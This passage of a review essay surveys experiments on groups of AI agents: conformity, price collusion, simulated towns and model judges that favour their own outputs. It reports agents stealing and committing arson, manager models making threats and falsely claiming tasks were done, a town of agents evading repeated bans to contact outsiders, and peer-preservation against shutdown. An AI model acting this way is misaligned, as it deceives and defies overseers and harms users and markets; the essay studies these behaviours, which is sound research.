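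They had one model reply to a forum post and a second model reply to the first, using the same posts for every pair. Their main test used four models built on Llama-3.1-8B and counted *hedging*, meaning words that soften a claim. One of the four, R1-Distill, is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step. It hedged in 34 per cent of its replies to another copy of itself, but in only 16 per cent of its replies to versions with a different kind of post-training, called Tülu. That 18-point gap is larger than any difference in hedging they found between model families when they compared one similar model from each.

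The result depends heavily on R1-Distill. For each of the other three models, the choice of partner changed the hedging rate by at most 8 points. R1-Distill is also an unusual member of the Llama family, because Meta trained its base model and DeepSeek did the post-training, so a single brand name describes its ancestry poorly.

The study offers little evidence on conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also counted how often one model challenged another, but their word-matching method agreed with an AI judge barely more often than chance, and they treat those counts as exploratory. The method passed the same check for hedging, though its agreement with the judge on the Llama models was only fair.

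### Simulated towns

The most direct comparison of uniform and mixed populations comes from Emergence AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it builds autonomous agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. When the company published its first simulations in 2026, its chief executive argued that such agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*.

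Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes five simulated towns of ten agents each. The towns had the same roles, tools and starting conditions, and differed only in the models that ran the agents. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for some forbidden acts. They also had to perform certain tasks to get energy to survive. The simulation was meant to run for 15 days.

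| Town | Crimes | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Ran for the full 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within a week |

Donmez (2026) reports these figures in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*. They come from one representative run of each town. Emergence AI says it ran each version several times, and that the numbers varied but the general pattern held.

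The four uniform towns show that copies of one model do not necessarily live in harmony. Gemini agents attacked one another and burned things down, while GPT-5-mini agents kept the peace but failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Fortune (2026) reports that agents in the Claude town approved 98 per cent of the proposals they voted on. This agreement may reflect cohesion or just conformity, since agents that reason alike will approve the same proposals whether or not the proposals are good.

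A fifth town mixed the models. Fortune reported that it had the most disagreement and the most substantive debate. Its agents also formed factions. Claude agents, which had committed no crimes when grouped only with other Claude agents, stole from and intimidated others. One agent voted to remove itself and its partner after the two committed arson.

Emergence AI takes the change in the Claude agents as evidence that safe models can become unsafe when placed with other models. The agents' weights and roles had not changed, so if the pattern is reliable, their surroundings must explain it. But in the mixed town, the Claude agents also had worse-behaved neighbours. An agent whose neighbours steal may start stealing in self-defence or by imitation, and would perhaps do the same if those neighbours were copies of itself with different instructions. Separating these explanations would require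 adding either well-behaved agents running another model or badly behaved Claude agents to an all-Claude town.

Models differ in how they treat other AI systems. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* introduces a test in which one model manages another that refuses to do a task. As managers, Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the result. All the other models made threats, and Grok and Gemini also falsely claimed that the task was complete. Models from other developers were more coercive when the instructions called them managers instead of peers, though they were also more likely to suspect a test when called managers. Given such large differences, adding a new model to a group can cause conflict simply because that model is aggressive, whatever its relation to the rest.

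In September 2026, Emergence AI released a second round with newer models. Seven towns each ran on a single model and an eighth mixed them, according to Inc. Russia. Most towns ran for 16 days but the mixed town ran for 21, so simple counts are hard to compare. The researchers also sent the agents malicious links and a forged memo about a law that would shut them down. No town checked the memo before acting on it. In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) says only that the results "purport to show" how agents respond to such shocks.

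The town that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case of a uniform group pursuing its own goal. Its agents decided that their economy needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. Inc. Russia reports that the plan survived four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in the agents' instructions. When the researchers finally cut off access, the agents took a collective vow of silence and exchanged about 81 per cent fewer messages.

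In this case, ten copies of one model acted together against the wishes of the people in charge. However, this is a single episode, and the agents had talked and shared a history for days. They could have developed the goal together, as a mixed group might, rather than bringing it with them from training.

### The comparison that is missing

The table places these experiments in the four combinations of model and objective. Where a study used several instructions, it appears more than once.

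| | Same objective | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | Anthropic's game-building groups; El Kandoussi's copies of Llama; Long and Teplica's four copies with collective instructions | Anthropic's three languages; the teams of Paliskara and colleagues; Long and Teplica's four copies with selfish instructions; Emergence AI's uniform towns |
| **Different models** | El Kandoussi's seven models; Long and Teplica's pairs with collective instructions | Long and Teplica's pairs with selfish instructions; Emergence AI's mixed towns |

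The towns fit only loosely, because their agents had to survive individually as well as run a community. The forum replies that Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected do not fit at all, because the models had no objective beyond answering.

The evidence is strongest for copies of the same model with different objectives. Two research groups have studied them with current models and realistic tools, and found that sharing weights does not stop agents from fighting or from letting down one another's users. The evidence is thinnest for different models with different objectives, consisting of a 2025 study of a point game whose players did not communicate and simulations by a company with an interest in the result.

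Most experiments on capability give different models the same objective, but they measure whether the team gets the right answer and seldom whether its members obstruct one another. El Kandoussi's groups come closest to a test of this, and in them some members took over the work of a member that had failed. No experiment of this kind has so far suggested that a difference in models is enough to cause conflict.

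A small extension of Anthropic's experiment would fill both gaps. Researchers could give three agents either the same target language or different ones, and run each version with three copies of a single model, repeated for every model, and with a mixed group containing one copy of each. They could then measure how much conflict comes from the instructions, how much from the tendencies of particular models, and how much from mixing models.

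## Experiments on uniform groups: conformity and collusion

The ten Claude agents that defied Emergence AI's researchers had days of shared history as well as shared weights. Simpler experiments measure conformity directly by removing the history and the task and giving agents only a choice to make. But agents that make the same choice are not necessarily working toward anything, and on many tasks the group fails if its members all choose the same thing.

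### How agents follow a majority

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested whether groups of language-model agents reach agreement without any reward for doing so. Each group had 10 to 1,000 agents, all running on the same model.

Half of the agents began with an opinion called "k" and half with one called "z". At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it all the other agents' current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. The prompt called the others "friends" and listed them under random names, so an agent had no reason to think it was dealing with copies of itself.

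Let m be the group's average opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports the first option, −1 if everyone supports the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. If 30 agents out of 50 support the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then joins the majority 60 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 does so 77 per cent of the time. With β = 0, it chooses at random.

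Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet in which each atom tends to align with the average direction of the others, while heat disturbs it at random. A large β corresponds to a cold magnet. The average opinion m settles where m = tanh(βm). The only solution is an even split if β is 1 or less, but a lasting majority forms if β is above 1, though some agents may keep dissenting.

Unanimity requires a stronger force. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent breaks ranks with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents contains about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. That number is below one when

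β > ½ ln N

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. It is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, and the critical group size is where it drops below the threshold. Beyond that size, the time needed to reach consensus grows exponentially.

The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested, so its limit is unknown. The evidence for the largest groups is thin because GPT-4 Turbo's time to agree at 1,000 agents comes from one run and the researchers inferred Claude's result from its measured force. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so these sizes are weak evidence about current systems, although the more capable models generally had higher limits.

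*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) suggests that the limit may reflect how accurately a model can count a long list, rather than a social effect. In its tests, models followed a three-to-one majority perfectly in groups of every size, and had more trouble in larger groups only when the majority was slim. De Marzo and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer. A simple way to settle the question would be to give agents the totals instead of the list.

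De Marzo and colleagues' experiment measured conformity, although they call a unanimous group cohesive. The agents chose between two letters, neither of which was better, and no task depended on the choice. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation but do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Conventions that no member prefers

In other experiments, agents do gain from agreeing. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses the *naming game*, a standard model of how conventions arise. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they do not. Each agent remembers only its own recent encounters. According to NERDS (2026), a Copenhagen research group that includes one of the study's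 authors, the agents are not told that they belong to a larger group.

To study large populations with less computation, Flint and colleagues first measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, and then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words, with a single model per population. The simulations agreed closely with direct runs of the models.

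The group's choice often differed from what its members would have chosen alone. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but populations settled on "African" in 63 per cent of runs at the smallest size shown and in all runs at the largest. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", yet populations of six or more usually settled on "gay". Testing a single instance would not have revealed either result. An agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, can differ from its responses after a few encounters, and those later responses drive the population's choice.

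In a small population, a few chance matches at the start can decide which word the agents agree on. These chance effects average out as the population grows, and beyond some size every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

These large populations usually agreed, unlike the large groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied. This may be because an agent in the naming game reads the same amount however many other agents there are, which fits the idea that long lists caused the earlier failures. But the naming game also rewards agreement, which could also explain the difference.

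Populations of different models can also settle on opposite choices. Given "her" and "his", the Qwen and Phi populations each settled on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama populations each settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models behaved almost identically. A population of both Qwen and GPT-4o agents would combine these opposing tendencies, but Flint and colleagues did not test mixed populations.

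### How a mixed group might follow a majority

The majority rule itself does not require agents to share a model. If each agent in a mixed group followed the majority with its own force, the weakest conformists would largely determine whether the group became unanimous. Take 50 agents, half with a force of 3 and half with a force of 1.5. When nearly everyone agrees, the expected number of dissenters is

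25/(1 + e⁶) + 25/(1 + e³) ≈ 1.2

If all 50 had the average force of 2.25, there would be about 0.5. The mixed group would be unanimous less often than a uniform group with the same average force.

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed rule of the same kind, which predicts an agent's next opinion from its own leaning and the opinions of the agents connected to it. The agents had different personas, and each connection between them was either friendly or unfriendly. They exchanged short messages giving their reasons over eight rounds. The main data came from 9,600 groups of 32 agents, and each group ran on one of four small models.

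The researchers fitted the rule to some of the questions and tested it on others, where it predicted the agents' opinions much better than standard methods did. It also worked on kinds of network they had not used for fitting. The agents therefore influenced one another in a regular way despite their different personas. But the agents within each group differed in persona, not in model, so the results do not show whether agents from different developers would follow the same rule.

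The same experiment shows that social influence can also correct mistakes. On mathematics questions, groups moved from a wrong majority to the correct answer more often than from a correct majority to a wrong answer, and agents with the correct answer had the most influence. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved groups to the political right. Following a majority is much less risky when its members have to give reasons that others can check.

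### When the same idea occurs to everyone

The naming game only requires agents to make the same choice, but many real tasks require them to make different choices, which copies do badly if they all have the same idea. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on one model started at once, and 18 of them created a branch of the shared code named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have coordinated through messages. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures.

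In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. Mutual defection was also a stable outcome for similar players in the threshold game.

In the most wasteful example, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs through a queue on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. Each agent had a sensible reason to ask often, but their combined requests blocked the system they all needed. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000.

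Anthropic picked out these striking cases and had no mixed group for comparison. The company expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claudes. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a better-controlled experiment in which 50 GPT agents chose between roads. Journeys took 64.4 minutes when every agent received the same tip and 94.8 minutes when every agent also received the same warning, almost as long as with no information (96.4). For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the warning added only about 5 minutes. The harm from giving every agent the same information evidently depends on how the model reacts to it.

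Conformity can also stop a group from using what its members know. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four copies of a model. The facts shared by all four pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. After discussion, a majority chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes with Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of people make the same mistake, so explaining it does not require shared weights.

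Sameness helps, though, when agents can tell themselves apart and all think of the same rule for dividing the work. If 30 copies are numbered and each expects the others to take the job that matches their number, they can avoid choosing the same job without exchanging messages. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on such rules, but its success will depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to collaborate.

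### Too many requests for one resource

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied crowding with a game based on the El Farol Bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only if it is not too full. In each round, three or four agents independently decide whether to request one unit of a shared resource. An agent wins a point if it requests and the total stays within capacity, or if it stays away and the total exceeds capacity. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents cannot communicate, and they see only recent totals and their own results.

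The main comparison used four agents and two units. If each agent requests at random with probability 1/2, three or more do so in 5/16 of rounds, overloading the system 31.25 per cent of the time. Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that the larger models detect similar patterns in the recent history and therefore act in the same way.

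The random standard is a demanding one, because the agents' goal was to win points rather than to prevent overload. Requesting wins if at most one of the other three agents requests, and staying away wins if all three do. If everyone requests with probability p, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

which gives p ≈ 0.65. Four independent, self-interested agents that play this way overload the system 57 per cent of the time. The smaller models did slightly better than that. Only the result for the larger models needs a further explanation.

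Synchronised behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. Overload requires at least three requests, so at a rate of 72.5 per cent the agents made at least 2.2 requests per round on average, which is more than the two units available, however the requests were timed. A separate set of runs with three agents and one unit supports this. When all three agents were instructed to be optimistic, they overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds, although their choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated. Three independent agents that each request 80 per cent of the time would produce about the same result.

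The instruction mattered more than the size of the model. Groups told to follow trends reached 81 per cent overload, and groups told to be contrarian reached 70 per cent. Cautious groups reached 25 per cent, close to the 25.9 per cent expected from random choice calibrated to that capacity. Mori and Johnson call these groups homogeneous because their members shared a personality. They did not compare groups running on one model with groups running on several, so their results do not show the effect of mixing models.

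Even the comparison of large and small models is uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the 43 runs differed in several ways at once, including the agents' personalities and the method used to add randomness. Some of the reported figures also seem inconsistent. In the four-agent runs with large models, 19 of 20 agents fell into a category whose members took part in overload in 21 per cent of rounds on average. If the 72.5 per cent figure comes from these runs, those 20 agents must have averaged at least 54 per cent. The category's average would then be above 21 per cent even if its other 23 members had never taken part in an overload.

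### Private channels and public prices

Agents that fail to share a queue may still cooperate well when they can profit together at someone else's expense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they only watch and match one another's moves. Anthropic's pricing game made both possible.

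Between three and eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this game, called Bertrand competition, a seller can win customers by slightly undercutting its rivals, so competition should push prices down toward cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One argued in the first round that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

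When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. The important measure is how far prices rise above the competitive level, which Anthropic does not report.

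As in the three-language experiment, the agents in this game were copies of one model with different objectives, since each seller had its own profit to protect. The copies in the three-language experiment sabotaged one another, but the sellers cooperated once they had a private channel. This is probably because an agreement on prices let every seller succeed, while only one of the three target languages could win.

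### Does mixing models break up collusion?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether differences between sellers bring prices down. Their agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The agents set prices repeatedly without communicating or knowing how demand responded to price.

The theory behind the experiment assumes that sellers charge a high price until one of them undercuts, and then compete forever. Let δ be the value that a seller places today on one unit of next period's profit. If colluding earns π_c per period, undercutting earns π_d once and competing earns π_n, a seller does best to keep colluding when

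δ ≥ (π_d − π_c)/(π_d − π_n)

With profits of 20, 34 and 8, for example, δ must be at least 14/26, or about 0.54. Every seller has to meet this condition, so one impatient seller can end the arrangement. A seller that cannot see its rivals' prices also weakens the arrangement, because it cannot reliably detect and punish cheating.

Keppo and colleagues made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods. They also varied what the agents could see, paired language models with Q-learning agents (simpler programs that learn to set prices by trial and error), and paired models of different sizes.

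| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% |
| One with more data than the other | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| Larger and smaller versions of the language model (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 21% |

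Both agents used the same model, so the effect of unequal patience comes from a difference in objectives. Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one lowered prices about as much as one would expect if diversity itself had no special benefit, since the 10 per cent result is close to halfway between the results for two patient agents and two short-sighted ones.

In other studies, Q-learning agents collude with one another, as language models do, but the two kinds failed to sustain collusion together within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues think that the Q-learning agents could not interpret the language models' price signals. Two language models of different sizes, however, colluded almost as strongly as two of the same size. They took longer to settle, and the larger model set the high price while the smaller one followed. The experiment therefore supports mixing very different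 kinds of algorithm, but not mixing similar language models.

Adding more copies of the same model had a larger effect. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36 per cent, but four raised them by only 11 per cent and five by only 3 per cent. Without a private channel, a uniform group does not automatically coordinate, and coordination becomes harder as the group grows.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) directly tested the cheapest current model from each of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning set to its minimum. Each market had four sellers. Four kinds of market used a single model, six used two copies each of two models, and one used all four models. Each of these 11 kinds ran 20 times for 200 periods, without communication.

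Lee measured collusion as the share of the possible extra profit that sellers captured, where 0 is the profit expected under competition and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit, the most they could earn together. Uniform markets of Claude agents captured 79 per cent, Gemini agents 72 per cent and DeepSeek agents 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, but their customers were no better off, because the agents drifted to prices so high that buyers stopped buying.

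Overall, the mixed markets did not differ significantly from the uniform ones. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the uniform markets of the models in them, while those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. A model's pricing habits were a better guide to collusion than its developer. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, which used 2025 models, found large differences even within one company's range. In that study, 75 per cent of games with xAI's Grok 4 received a high score for illegality, compared with 19 per cent of games with its Grok 3 Beta.

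In Lee's mixed markets, some cartel members profited at another's expense. Gemini agents opened with the highest prices and kept them high, but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which charged a few cents less and took the customers. The cartel survived because Gemini agents seldom punished the others. Once a market had settled, they responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting their own price. Two GPT agents, however, were enough to keep any market from settling.

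In another experiment, which Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents choose quantities to sell instead of prices. They reached a similar conclusion, finding that pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model.

Economists have other grounds to worry about uniform pricing software. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, use a mathematical model to show that customers fare worse when firms' predictions about them are more strongly correlated. Keppo and colleagues and Lee both cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). It found that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The study does not establish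 whether two different programs would compete harder than two copies of the same program.

### Organisations that behave worse than single agents

A group may harm outsiders without any agreement among its members. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of agents with agents working alone on 12 tasks. Some teams acted as a consultancy advising on business problems, and others built software products. The teams achieved more of their business goals than single agents did, but followed ethical rules less well.

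Single agents still looked more ethical than teams when Shen and colleagues left out refusals, so the difference was not simply due to single agents refusing more tasks. People who rated a sample without knowing which answers came from teams also found the difference.

The researchers attribute the problem to the way teams divide work. An agent that handles one narrow part of a job may overlook an ethical limit on the whole job, even if it would have respected that limit when doing all the work itself. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct the others.

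## Experiments on mutual checking: whether models can police one another

The well-behaved agents in those teams did nothing about their teammates' misconduct. Honeybee workers, by contrast, eat nearly every worker-laid egg they find. They can tell these eggs from a queen's, they gain genetically by removing them, and they don't spare the eggs of their full sisters. AI systems could police one another this way only if they notice offences, are willing to act on them, and don't spare related models.

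Most of the evidence on whether models notice offences and favour related models comes from experiments in which one language model judges another's answers. A wrong answer is hardly misconduct, but a model that overlooks wrong answers, or excuses them when they come from a related model, is unlikely to be better at policing more serious offences.

### How alike two models' mistakes are

A checker that shares the false belief behind an answer will approve the answer. Estimating how often this happens requires a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement is a poor measure because accurate models often agree even when their mistakes have nothing in common. If two models with unrelated errors each get 90 per cent of questions right, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

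Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each draws its answer according to the probabilities it assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement one would expect from two independent models that are just as accurate. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has m options, then

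c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(m − 1)

With ten options and p₁ = p₂ = 0.7, this comes to 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50. If the models actually agree 60 per cent of the time, κ is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative κ means that they agree less often. CAPA extends an older measure, error consistency, but differs from it by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

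Goel and colleagues then had 9 models judge 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each of the 39 answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each judge was to each model it judged. The judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing a correct answer.

Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent against 41). Some of the correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

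This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct whoever wrote it. Either way, the judge misses the mistake.

Choosing a judge from another developer may also help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the tests were multiple-choice, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued in agents doing long tasks.

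### What a second opinion is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors in a panel of somewhat newer models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of the majority of 100 human annotators.

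The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, by the formula for effective group size. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Some of these errors are understandable, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, but human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models'.

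These figures also give a rough idea of how well one model would check another. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation φ, then when the first is wrong the second is wrong too with probability

p + φ(1 − p)

The judges' average error rate was 0.32, so a checker would also be wrong on about 59 per cent of the first model's mistakes (0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.59). The figure would be 32 per cent for an independent checker with the same accuracy and 100 per cent for a copy that always gave the same answer. Of the 36 possible pairs in Kohli's panel, 34 combine different families, so the 59 per cent mostly describes checkers from another family. These would probably catch somewhat more than 41 per cent of the mistakes, because a checker that is wrong in a different way would still disagree with the first model's answer.

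*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten open-weight judges, whose combined votes were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors.

### Noticing a source that lies

Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice when they are being lied to, which is a different problem from detecting honest mistakes. In each episode, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but because the scouts' areas overlapped, the lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

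Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple strategies, one that trusts every scout and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the two Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the better strategy.

The scouts were scripts, so the experiment cannot show whether a model is slower to suspect a copy of itself. It also measured only the listener's decisions. A listener that ignores a liar protects its own work, but it polices the liar only if it also warns the others.

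Making models more suspicious in general would not solve the problem. A group that distrusts claims made by only one member would be harder to deceive, but it would do even worse on Anthropic's test with scattered facts, where the right choice depended on what single members knew. In Anthropic's view, current models know in the abstract that sources have motives and that a consensus can be wrong, but do not act on this knowledge unless someone prompts them.

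### Measuring self-preference

Language models can sometimes recognise their own writing, so they could be more lenient when checking models like themselves. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that the better a model was at recognising its own answers, the more it preferred them to another model's. Pombal, Rei and Martins found the same pattern in newer models in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

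*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of closely related models, more highly than it deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test or a text contains no commas. They look only at answers that fail, and divide the rate at which a judge passes its own by the rate at which it passes those of unrelated models. A judge that passes 12 per cent of its own failed answers and 8 per cent of unrelated models' has a ratio of 1.5, while a judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1.

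The table shows the results for seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Accuracy when judging code | Self-preference ratio, code | Self-preference ratio, written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
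| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

GPT-5 judges other models' code so accurately that even a modest error rate on its own code produces a large ratio. Its ratio of 20 therefore probably does not mean that it passes most of its own bad code. On written instructions, only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1.

The best models' mistakes may be harder to spot in general, but that does not account for the high ratios. Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how well all twelve judges had done on them, and GPT-5 still had ratios between 7 and 15 in the three groups where they could be measured.

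However, this control does not account for mistakes specific to one model. GPT-5 may have written faulty code because it misread the problem, and it may misread the problem in the same way when judging the code. It would then approve the code even if it had no bias toward its own work.

### Loyalty or familiarity

If models favour their own answers out of loyalty rather than shared opinion, telling a judge who wrote each answer should strengthen that preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with medical questions, comparing the rank an answer got from its own author with the rank the same answer got from outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than outsiders did, but revealing the models' identities reduced the bias by about 8 per cent. *UDA* (2025) found a similar drop in large models, but smaller models favoured themselves more when they saw the names.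 It also found that some models rate their own answers lower than other judges do.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of bias toward a whole model family. The study used four open-weight families, and no model judged its own answers. In each comparison, a judge chose the better of two answers to the same question, each from a different family. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, for 9,312 judgements in all.

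Awuni and colleagues measure bias by comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make the family with the best answers look the most biased. In the table, support is the average share of comparisons that a family wins.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Corrected bias | Bias by the obvious method |
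|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Yi's judge appears impartial under the obvious method, but only because Yi's answers were the weakest. After correcting for this, all four judges favour answers from their own family, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the answers as a control for quality did not shrink the effect.

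Much of the judges' preference for their own model family seems to come from familiarity. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of family fell by 61 per cent. This is a statistical association, so it does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

The order of the answers affected the judge's choice much more than the model family did. In 55 per cent of pairs, the judge's choice changed when the answers swapped places. *Play Favorites* (2025), which adjusts for quality differently, found that Claude and GPT judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

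Models do favor related models when judging, but the bias is usually modest and looks more like a preference for familiar text than for kinship itself. A model that prefers predictable text will also be lenient toward an unrelated model that writes the same way. A bee that spared her full sisters' eggs, by contrast, would do so because selection had favored it.

### Protecting a peer from shutdown

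A checker that detects an offence may still not report it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, describes *peer-preservation*, in which a model acts without instruction to prevent another AI system from being shut down.

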